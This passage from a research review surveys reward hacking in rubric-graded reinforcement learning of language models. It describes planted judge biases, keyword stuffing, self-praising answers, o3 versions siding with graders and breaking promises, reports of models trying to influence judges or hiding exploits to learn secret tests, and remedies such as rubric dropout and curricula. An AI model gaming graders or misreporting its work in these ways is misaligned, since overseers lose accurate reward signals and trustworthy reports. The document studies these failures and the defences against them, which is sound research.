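Rarity may matter more, because GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in its samples, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how often the behaviour appears. The researchers use rarity to explain the two settings without gaming, and it could explain the late onset of self-praise just as well. Varying a behaviour's frequency separately from its link to quality would help distinguish the two explanations.

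### How fast the gaming spreads

Policies usually exploited a preference quickly once they had found it. In five of the six runs, the favoured behaviour became at least 40% more common over the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format run on VerInstruct, where the share of answers with the favoured format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

The format was also the hardest behaviour for the model to produce. When the researchers put each preference into the prompt as an instruction, the untrained Qwen3-4B satisfied the second judge 100% of the time for the favoured words, 98.7% for blessing phrases, 95% for self-praise and 66% for the format. They infer that a policy exploits a preference more slowly when the behaviour is harder for it to produce. This is plausible, but the evidence is one difficult preference in one dataset.

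The size of the bonus had little effect on this speed. On HealthBench, the favoured words reached 20% of answers at step 139 with $\alpha = 0.3$ and at step 80 with $\alpha = 1.0$. The rise from 20% to 60% then took 29 steps with the smaller bonus and 20 with the larger one. For the format, the rise from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps at every bonus size. The researchers take this as further evidence that difficulty determines the speed.

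GRPO's rescaling provides another explanation. If the answers in a group differ only in whether they earn the bonus, their advantages are the same whether the bonus is 0.3 or 1.0. Its size matters mainly while differences in rubric scores can still outweigh it. A small bias in a real judge could therefore spread almost as fast as a large one when the sampled answers are otherwise of similar quality.

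### What the policies lost

The researchers then tested the trained policies without the planted bonus. The table shows HealthBench scores for the policies trained on HealthBench and IFBench scores for those trained on VerInstruct. IFBench tests instruction following.

| Training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Rubric reward with no planted preference | 47.4 | 33.3 |
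| Certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Blessing phrases | 43.2 | no gaming |
| Three-part format | no gaming | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Every policy that gamed the reward did worse than the control. On HealthBench, policies that learned the favoured words or blessing phrases still scored slightly higher than the original model, but they lost most of the gain from training. Self-praise was much more damaging, leaving the policy 11.3 points below the control and 6.7 points below where it started. On IFBench, all three planted preferences left the policy worse than the original model. Each score comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

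The policy had hundreds of steps of fairly clean training before self-praise appeared in its responses, yet it finished with the lowest score on both tests. A developer therefore can't assume that gains made during a long period without visible gaming will last.

On Arena-Hard, which uses a model as its judge, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the control and 10.3 for the original model. The researchers suspect that the self-praise misled the Arena-Hard judge. A developer who relied on this result would miss the gaming and conclude that the planted preference had helped.

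### Controlled evidence on keyword stuffing

The runs that favoured certain words are the most direct evidence that a judge's preference can cause keyword stuffing, because that preference is the only planned difference between each run and its control. The favoured vocabulary centred on "empower" on VerInstruct, and on HealthBench it was a closing that invites the user to "feel free" to ask more. That closing spread from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps. Automated readers of the VerInstruct log also reported repeated "empower" phrases and increasingly long answers. A yes/no bonus doesn't grow with each repetition, so the policy may have learned to repeat the words because this made the second judge more likely to detect them.

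The losses were 3.0 points on HealthBench and 6.0 on IFBench, compared with the controls. They show that a policy can pay a real price in quality for words that add nothing, but a planted bonus differs from a real judge's bias in ways that limit how far the figures apply:

- The bonus is worth half of a perfect rubric score. A real judge that falls for a keyword usually gives away only the weight of one criterion.
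- The second judge looks for the favoured words in every answer. A real judge's leniency varies with the prompt and the rest of the answer, which makes it harder for a policy to learn.
- The bonus has a ceiling. Once every answer in a group earns it, it cancels out of the GRPO advantages and no longer affects training. A preference for length has no such ceiling, because an answer can always be longer.
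- The favoured words have no connection with the rubric. In ordinary training, keyword stuffing uses the words of a criterion, and these often overlap with real content.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, using rewards closer to real grading criteria. The rewards were word-level measures that take little compute and stand in for what a judge would assess, including how much the answer overlapped with the document. The models learned to copy the document verbatim. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, they stated the right answer themselves 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the original model. A judge that checked only whether the text was faithful to the document would still have rated the copied passages highly.

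Copying did less harm when a policy stated its answer first, because the copied text then only cluttered a correct response. A format penalty, a common safeguard against gaming, increased copying. The copying rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 when Nagori only cleaned the text. None of these policies trained on a rubric, and the reward counted words instead of using a judge. The results therefore show what happens when a judge responds only to wording, whereas real rubric judges respond to meaning at least some of the time.

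### Finding the onset from training logs

A developer has no separate record of the judge's bias, so the CHERRL researchers also tested whether an agent could tell from an ordinary training log when reward hacking began. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent receives each step's prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the first judge's score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, hypothesizes what has changed, and counts how often the suspected behaviour occurs at different steps to narrow down when it became common.

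The table compares the agent with two alternatives across the six runs that had gaming. Claude Code is a general coding agent that received the same log but none of the special tools. The fixed monitor examined three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Total error is the sum of the distances, in steps, from the reference onsets. Error outside the range counts only the distance from the nearest end of each reference range.

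| Detector | Total error | Error outside the range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor, Qwen3.5-plus | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |

The detection agent was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs. The format run accounts for 82 of the agent's 120 steps of error, though its estimate there still fell inside the wide reference range. Claude Code did worse with the same underlying model, so the agent's tools and search procedure seem to matter. Each run cost only about five cents.

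The fixed monitor missed the problem in all three HealthBench runs. A single medical answer that ends by inviting more questions looks normal, and the problem shows only when nearly every answer ends that way. Giving the monitor the training scores didn't help.

The test provides little evidence about false alarms, because gaming occurred in all six runs. An agent that looks for a behaviour that becomes more common during training will probably find one in most logs, and some of these behaviours are improvements. The agent also read each log after training had finished, when the favoured behaviour was widespread and easy to recognise. Finding when the behaviour began is easier at that point than flagging it at step 70 of a run in progress.

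The agent can date the onset of a bias accurately and still misidentify the bias. A version built on Qwen3.5-397B placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench within one step but described the cause as a format template, and it described the "feel free" closings as self-praise. A developer who acted on these labels might penalise the wrong behaviour and leave the real cause in place. The planted preferences also leave obvious traces in the text, while an unsupported medical claim that a judge accepts might leave none.

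### Inferring a hidden rubric from scores

The policies in CHERRL learned from scores alone a preference that nobody had described to them. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether frontier models can do something similar through deliberate experiment, without training. In these tests, run at the research group Fulcrum, an agent writes instructions for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which then writes poems. Claude Opus 4.6 scores the poems against a hidden rubric based on a particular poet's style. The agent sees the poems and their scores but never the rubric, and each score uses up part of a fixed budget.

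Since some rubrics are harder than others, the researchers rescaled the results:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{S - S_{\text{blind}}}{S_{\text{visible}} - S_{\text{blind}}}$$

Here $S$ is the average score with the agent's final instructions, $S_{\text{blind}}$ is the average with no guidance, and $S_{\text{visible}}$ is the average when the instructions come from a policy that can read the rubric. A result of 0 means the agent learned nothing useful, and 1 means it did as well as if it had seen the rubric.

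Across five rubrics, with three runs of each, performance improved as the budget grew. Claude Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 with smaller budgets, but it levelled off and did about as well as Opus 4.6 with the largest. In one run, Fable 5 had a budget of 1,000 scores on the Milton rubric, the hardest of the five. It first compared broad styles and found that high Romantic verse scored 4.1, while contemporary free verse scored 3.0. It then looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, added the promising ones to its instructions and tested the effect of removing them. After 36 batches and 478 poems, its instructions averaged 6.19 on new topics, which closed 91% of the gap.

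This run was an illustration, not an average result. Girit and colleagues also designed their rubrics so that each partial discovery would raise the score. Matching the rubric was the assigned task, so a high score here isn't reward hacking, and the experiment doesn't test whether the poems were better by any other standard. But according to a post reproduced on the link site backlist, Fable once tried to influence the judge directly instead of improving the poems.

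Keeping a rubric secret is therefore weak protection if a model can collect enough scores. In ordinary rubric training, the policy games the reward without ever reading the rubric. Someone with enough of a grader's preferences might even be able to write out its criteria. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes training a model to write rubrics, rewarding it for how closely a judge using the rubric reproduces a reward model's preferences. The method is meant to make the reward model easier to interpret, but it could also expose a secret rubric.

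Keeping a rubric secret should work better when its criteria apply to only one prompt. Every poem in a Fulcrum run faced the same rubric, so each score helped with the next attempt. But scores on other patients' questions, however many, would not reveal that one patient needs 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, where each prompt had its own rubric, training closed only about a quarter of the gap between the policy's original score and its score when it could read the rubric. That policy was far smaller than Fable 5 and couldn't plan experiments, so the comparison is loose. A policy trained on many prompts can learn from its scores only what the rubrics have in common, such as credit for disclaimers, and the judge's habits.

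## What model developers report from their own training

In the planted-bias experiments, researchers deliberately made self-praise raise the reward. Developers who train models for practical use have seen the same behaviour with ordinary judges. Their accounts often involve larger models and more varied tasks than most experiments, so they can show that a problem occurs in practice, but they rarely show how often. Developers also choose which failures to describe, and have more reason to describe the ones they have fixed.

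### Answers that praise themselves

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, describe a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, by models, or by both together. Each rubric applies to a whole dataset, a type of task or a single prompt. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on just over 5,000 examples selected from a pool of more than 900,000. Before training, they had the model answer candidate prompts and discarded those on which it scored very high or very low. Simply adding more rubrics brought marginal gains.

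In the first training runs, which targeted only a few abilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in answers with unusually high rewards. Their published defence targets two patterns: opening an answer by praising the user's question, and praising the answer itself, for example in a note that calls it well structured and comprehensive. In later training, an answer that did either got a reward of zero, whatever its other merits.

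The published version of this defence is a set of instructions for a language model, which can make mistakes like any other judge, although Huang and colleagues call it a deterministic filter. The instructions also cover only the first sentence, which the model must isolate and check for praise of the question, so a compliment in the second sentence would probably go undetected.

The researchers report that the defence prevented sudden jumps in reward that had made further training ineffective, and that it allowed longer runs. They don't report how common the praise was before or after the defence, or compare otherwise identical runs with and without it. Their account is good evidence that flattery and self-praise can disrupt rubric training, but it doesn't show whether the policy learned subtler replacements.

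He, Li and colleagues at Meta (*AdvancedIF*, 2025) saw similar behaviour in a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time. When they trained it to follow complicated instructions, early policies added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" These remarks inflated the judge's scores.

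The team added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of odd artifacts, such as very verbose self-evaluation, and it must be complete, with no cut-off final sentence. When the team removed these criteria, the policy tended to produce such artifacts or overlong responses.

The added criteria were powerful because failing either one reduced an answer's reward to 0. The team gave a reward of 1 only to answers that met every criterion. Under a weighted sum, self-praise could still increase the reward if it persuaded the judge to credit several other criteria.

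Meta also trained a better judge. Human annotators marked answers criterion by criterion and explained their decisions. Meta first trained a copy of Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts, then rewarded it for matching the human marks on about 14,000 more. Its F1 score against human marks rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. He and colleagues found the untrained judge easier to game, but they judged this by reading answers and did not count cases. Their evidence for the two added criteria has the same weakness, so their claim to have fully addressed the problem is too strong.

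The trained policy improved on two tests graded by o3-mini, which had not supplied the training reward. The share of AdvancedIF answers that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, and the score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, rose from 37.4 to 40.3. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, although there was little room for improvement.

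The team also compared its all-or-nothing reward with one based on the fraction of criteria met. The all-or-nothing reward scored higher overall, 58.1% to 53.6%, but the benchmark uses the same all-or-nothing rule. A third reward, which averaged the two, is reported to have scored 55.7%, but its scores in the benchmark's three categories average only 52.8%, which would put it last.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2, also guarded against both kinds of praise. DigitalOcean's summary of the model's training lists rules against opening with praise and against justifying the answer. A separate check tests for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Three developers, using different models and judges, wrote rules against much the same behaviour. This suggests that model judges commonly give too much credit to answers that confidently assess themselves, although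 Meta's team knew of the work at Ant Group and may have been looking for this problem.

### Gains on one kind of task and losses on another

Training a policy on rubrics for one kind of task can also make it worse at another, which Huang and colleagues call the "seesaw effect". Training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered scores by 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, which both test how well a model follows exact constraints. Training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, by 2.2 points. Training on both kinds of rubrics together often reduced overall performance.

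They therefore trained in stages, with instruction following first and more open-ended tasks later. The final model averaged 70.5 on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, compared with 65.3 before training and 68.1 for the far larger DeepSeek-V3. More than a third of the total gain came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing. Without it, the average gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.9. The IFEval score still fell by 1.9 points.

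The paper's introduction cites a gain of about 4 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems as a sign that training did not damage general ability. In the full results, scores also fell by 4.3 points on a coding test and 2.7 on GPQA-Diamond. Average reasoning performance barely changed, so the broader claim holds, but someone who read only the introduction would expect a small improvement.

An example the team chose to show its control over style raises a different concern. The rubric specifies a plain, restrained narrative in short sentences and natural speech. The prompt asked the model when it had felt most alive. The original model said it had no personal experiences and invited the user to share a story. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps in the first person, including the line "My body was a symphony of ache".

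The story is invented, and that rubric has no criterion for whether the model's claims about its own life are true. Invention may be acceptable in fiction, but the user had asked a direct question. The answer also seems to fail the rubric's standards, since it is ornate and full of familiar images, yet the researchers present it as an example of plainer, more human writing. They also collected large-scale human ratings of answers and found that standard benchmark results did not consistently match them. This makes it harder to tell how readers received the style.

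DeepSeek's developers first took the opposite approach to competing tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that they combined reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in a single stage of reinforcement learning, because training on them in sequence can make a model forget earlier skills. Before this stage, the model learned from data produced by separate specialist models, which may have reduced the conflict. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers still trained specialists with reinforcement learning, but they replaced the combined stage with distillation, in which the final model learns to imitate the specialists on its own outputs. Different rewards then no longer compete within one run, though the final model still has to reconcile what the specialists learned.

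### Policies that grade themselves

Applying a rubric to a leading model's answers requires a judge capable of assessing them, and several developers use the model itself. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that Moonshot first taught Kimi K2 to judge by training it on existing preference data. One instance of the model then compared pairs of answers from another, using three sets of criteria. The first covers general qualities such as clarity and relevance, the second contains the rules against gaming, and the third contains criteria people wrote for particular tasks.

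Moonshot made some of these criteria mandatory and let the judge weigh the rest against its own assessment of quality, much as in implicit aggregation. It also kept training the judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that the judge's standards would improve along with the policy. This probably helps with factual and logical mistakes, but it is less clear that getting better at judging mathematics would help a model recognise a padded essay.

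DeepSeek has moved in the same direction over three generations. In 2024, it used DeepSeek-V3 to give feedback on the model's own answers to open-ended questions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that taking a majority vote of six judgements, instead of using one, raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the developers used rules to reward reasoning and agent tasks. For general requests, they used a judge with a separate rubric for each prompt.

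For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself acts as the judge on rubric-guided data, and reinforcement learning trains it to answer and judge at the same time. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, 50 times as many as the largest policy in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Developers therefore do use rubric-guided rewards at that scale, but this does not show whether such rewards are less prone to gaming there.

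*DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as "highly robust" and says the method needs only a small set of human annotations. A judge that learns alongside the policy may recognise new exploits that a frozen judge would miss. But the two share their knowledge, so if the policy has learned a false medical claim, the judge will probably accept it. In the research-plan study by Goel and colleagues, a policy learned to exploit a judge that was a frozen copy of the initial policy. Regular grading by an unrelated model, as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, would show whether training the judge prevents such exploitation.

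### Learning what a grader wants

So far, the gaming has consisted of particular habits, such as a model praising its own answer. A capable model might instead learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

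The researchers changed what the models believed by training them further on invented documents. One copy of each version learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that forced it to choose between completing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

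| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read the documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. But it became almost entirely honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the company's leaders did not. In 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also tended to side with the grader against users or developers more than earlier versions did.

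The grader in these documents is from training with verifiable rewards on code, so the experiment doesn't show that rubric training has the same effect. But both kinds of training use an automated grader, and a policy can earn more reward by predicting what the grader rewards. Rubrics may give the policy more to predict, since a model that can guess what a particular rubric contains could tailor each answer to it, but this is a conjecture. Also, the o3 versions were not the released model.

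Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Developers rarely publish such frequencies, but this one measures awareness of grading rather than gaming, and it doesn't separate rubric judges from other graders.

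Capable models can also exploit pass/fail checks, because an agent that can write and run code can attack the tests themselves. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

### Rubrics in a deployed search engine

Tencent's AI search service, Yuanbao, provides one of the few results from a product in use. In *From Relevance to Utility*, Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train the models that find documents for the service. A separate language model writes the answer from those documents, so the rubrics describe what a useful set of documents contains, and the policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the documents.

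To write a rubric, three language models first answer the query using web searches, and another step extracts and merges the requirements their answers suggest. A model then makes these requirements more specific by reading the top 15 documents that the existing system found. For a query about a new tablet, "performance" might become a particular speed increase over the previous generation. The system checks such facts against search results before they enter the rubric. The finished rubric gives points for required information and deducts them for defects.

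Three models learn from these rubrics. The first retrieves about 1,000 documents, the second ranks them and passes on about 20, and the third selects 3 to 8 of those. The third model trains with a variant of GRPO, using a DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge that scores each selection against the rubric.

Tencent ran the new system on 5% of its traffic for 14 days, took 1,000 queries from that period and had people compare the resulting answers with those of the previous system. The annotators didn't know which system had produced which answer. The reported improvement of 8.52% is the share of comparisons that the new system won minus the share it lost:

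$$\frac{N_{\text{better}} - N_{\text{worse}}}{N_{\text{better}} + N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{worse}}}$$

The 8.52% figure is the share of queries on which the new system gave a better answer minus the share on which it gave a worse one, not the amount by which answers improved. For example, the new system might have done better on 30% of queries and worse on 21.5%, with no clear difference on the rest. If half of the comparisons were ties, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

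The new selector alone gave a gain of 4.82%, the new ranking model alone 3.94%, and the new retrieval model alone 0.40%. The paper reports all three gains as statistically significant, but 0.40% is a net difference of about four queries in 1,000, which could be significant only if nearly all the other comparisons were ties.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics, because the new system used different training data and methods. For the selector, most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. Its average score for document usefulness was 9.45 out of 10 in the old system, 9.70 after it learned to imitate a stronger model's selections, and 9.73 after reinforcement learning. The stronger model's selections also reflected the rubrics, so the rubrics may have helped mainly by producing better examples to imitate.

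A separate test gives more direct evidence that the rubrics were useful. Lu and colleagues had people choose the better of two sets of documents in 2,000 comparisons, and measured how often the judge agreed with them.

| What the judge used | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 68.7% |
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| Full rubric with equal weights | 79.0% |
| Criteria from one model instead of three | 77.7% |
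| No detailed criteria from retrieved documents | 74.3% |
| No negative criteria | 72.8% |

In Tencent's experiments, negative criteria mattered most and weights hardly mattered. This differs from the medical experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, where removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the trained policy. Tencent's rubric writer worked from real documents, so it could list defects that occurred in them instead of predicting a policy's mistakes.

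The selector also had fewer ways to game its reward than a policy that writes answers. It could exploit a judge's errors by choosing documents that looked more useful than they were. But it couldn't add a sentence praising its own work, and it could pad its selection only with existing documents, up to a limit of eight.

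## Trials of remedies

Tencent's document selector was hard to game partly because it couldn't write text. Most policies can write text, so researchers have looked for rewards that are harder to game. When a remedy reduces reward hacking, it also helps identify a cause. A stronger judge gives less undeserved credit, which shows that judge error is one cause. Developers who added criteria against self-praise believed that omissions from the rubric were another, but they published no controlled comparison. Other trials have varied the reward during training, corrected the rubric before training, or changed what the judge looks for.

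### Training too long on a fixed rubric

*Rubric Dropout*, from a team led by Scale AI, first reports results without a remedy. The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and scientific prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the reference score. Both judges graded answers to medical prompts from HealthBench's hard subset and scientific prompts from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions. These prompts were outside the training set and had their own rubrics, so a policy couldn't score well just by fitting the criteria it had trained on.

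In the untreated medical run with the largest model, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. The training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the reference score peaked at 67.5% and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. Late in training, the untreated policy wrote mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of its science answers hit the length limit.

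The rubrics themselves explain some of this behaviour. One medical prompt is a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its 16 criteria include requirements for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two synonyms for the injury, each used at least twice. Another criterion requires a brief answer. Even a judge that applied this rubric perfectly would reward keyword stuffing and padding.

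### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

The team suspected that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because a trick that works once earns the same reward at every later step. Their remedy, dropout, hides a random part of each rubric whenever the prompt comes up:

$$\tilde{r}(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

This is the usual weighted score, except that $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ counts at this step and 0 if it is hidden. At least three criteria always count. The same criteria count for every answer in a GRPO group, so the scores remain comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric in one request, so dropout adds no judging work.

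The name comes from a standard technique for training neural networks, which switches off random units so that the network can't depend on any one of them. The researchers work out what the same idea does to rubric scores. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, hiding a fraction $f$ of the criteria multiplies every answer's average lead over its group by $1 - f$. The average direction of training doesn't change, so any benefit must come from the noise that dropout adds. The variance of an answer's lead is

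$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's mark on criterion $k$ and the group's average mark. Suppose that one answer is three points ahead because of a single criterion, and another is one point ahead on each of three criteria. With half the criteria hidden, both lead by 1.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first answer and only 0.87 for the second. Training should therefore learn more slowly from tricks that satisfy a single criterion than from broad improvements.

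The researchers treat this argument as motivation, not as an established explanation. It also suggests that dropout should do little to discourage padding that picks up a little credit on many criteria, because a padded answer of this kind has the same steady lead as a broadly better answer.

The table shows the average reference score between steps 400 and 600, after the untreated 8-billion-parameter runs had begun to decline.

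| Policy | Subject | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped most in science. But even with half the criteria hidden, the largest science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, so dropout prevented only about a quarter of the decline seen without it. Between steps 400 and 600, criteria that the training judge credited but the reference judge rejected made up 29.5% of all criteria, compared with 37.3% without dropout. A fixed reward therefore seems to be part of the problem but not most of it. This is a weak test, though, because every hidden criterion soon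 returns.

The medical results are less certain than they appear in the table. The team repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria hidden. One run scored 26.2, the figure used in the table, and the other scored 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. This three-point gap between identical set-ups is as large as the biggest medical gain, but the science gains for the 8-billion-parameter policy are more than twice that size.

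Which criteria are hidden may also matter. If two criteria require nearly the same thing, hiding each with probability one half removes both only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, which removes the shared requirement half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the team's six comparisons. The largest gain was again in the repeated medical setting, where the other pair of runs favoured ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

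The team also tried POW3R, a nearly opposite approach that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ. Its late medical score was 27.0, below the untreated run's 28.2, and its judge made slightly more errors in the policy's favour. The researchers suggest that the criteria on which answers differ are often the ones the policy is learning to game. They tested a simplified version in a single run, so the result is weak evidence against reweighting in general.

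### What dropout adds to stopping early

A developer could avoid most of the decline by stopping training sooner. Without dropout, the science policy peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average for the best dropout run. In medicine, the peaks barely differed, at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria hidden. In science, dropout raised the peak to 69.8%, but each peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements from a single run.

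Dropout mainly reduces the harm from stopping training at the wrong time. The training reward does not show when performance has peaked, because it averaged about 98% late in the medical runs with or without dropout. A reference judge can locate the peak, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Many developers could still afford it, since it only has to grade a test set occasionally. Dropout should be most useful when one policy trains on several kinds of task that peak at different times, because no single stopping point would suit them all.

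Dropout did more than delay the collapse by a few hundred steps. When the team extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the data, the dropout policies stayed ahead in both subjects. The team did not compare dropout with a simple length penalty, which might have prevented some of the same damage, since all the late science answers from the policy without dropout hit the length limit.

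### Adding criteria one at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) change the reward on a schedule rather than at random, as dropout does. They wanted to improve the short fiction of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, without human labels or a stronger judge, so they used a frozen copy of the original model to judge the model being trained.

They first trained each model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. Scores on the chosen criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. This is direct evidence that an incomplete reward can help at first and do harm later, even while the policy keeps improving on what the reward measures.

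Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. It starts with whether the story fits the prompt and ends, 12 criteria later, with originality. The newest criterion carries half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. For each criterion, the judge compares the policy's eight answers to a prompt in pairs, and an answer's reward is the share of the other answers that it beats:

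$$r^{(m)}(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j \text{ on criterion } m\,]$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

A model can supervise itself in this way if it recognises good stories more reliably than it writes them. Suppose that a judge chooses between two of the policy's answers. Motwani and colleagues prove that the average gain in quality from taking its choice, rather than a random answer, is

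$$\text{gap} = \mu\,\nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference in true quality between two answers, and $\nu$ is the judge's accuracy at picking the better one, minus one half, with pairs weighted by their difference in quality. If two answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge's weighted accuracy is 75%, its choice gains 0.05 on average over a random pick. For small updates, the improvement from training is proportional to the same product, $\mu\nu$. Progress stops if the policy's answers become equal in quality or the judge can no longer tell which is better. If the policy starts producing answers that the judge wrongly rates higher, $\nu$ can become negative, and training then makes the policy worse. Changing the criteria may keep the answers varied, but it doesn't give the judge new information.

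### Separating the curriculum from the pairwise comparisons

The full method changes the timing of the criteria and the way the judge applies them, so Motwani and colleagues also tested each change separately. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's on two sets of writing prompts.

| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
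| Static rubric, each story scored alone | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Static rubric with dropout, each story scored alone | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Static rubric, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Curriculum, each story scored alone | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Curriculum, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs, which raised the FictionBench win rate by 12.1 percentage points with a static rubric and by 18.2 with a curriculum. The curriculum added 4.3 points when the judge compared pairs, but slightly lowered the result when it scored stories one at a time. On Creative Writing v3, the curriculum changed results by about one point or less. Dropout helped on one set of prompts and hurt on the other.

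Small differences in this table mean little. A FictionBench evaluation uses 40 pairs of stories, and the judge assesses each pair seven times. The repeats average out some of the judge's randomness but add no stories, so the margin of error for one evaluation is around 14 points. There is better evidence that the full method beats a static rubric overall. Averaged over five training runs, the full method reached about 75%, while the static rubric levelled off between 55% and 65%.

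Three policies trained with the full method, each using a random order of the criteria instead of the one the researchers designed, won 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% of FictionBench comparisons. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust to the order. But on Creative Writing v3 the same three policies won 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%, so one of them was barely better than the untrained model.

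They argue that comparisons are harder to game because the standard rises as the policy improves. That can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO compares each answer with its own group even when the judge scores answers separately. The static reward came close to its maximum during training, and pairing probably helps more because a judge can still choose the better of two stories when both would earn nearly full marks. But if the judge favours ornate prose, comparing stories in pairs won't correct that.

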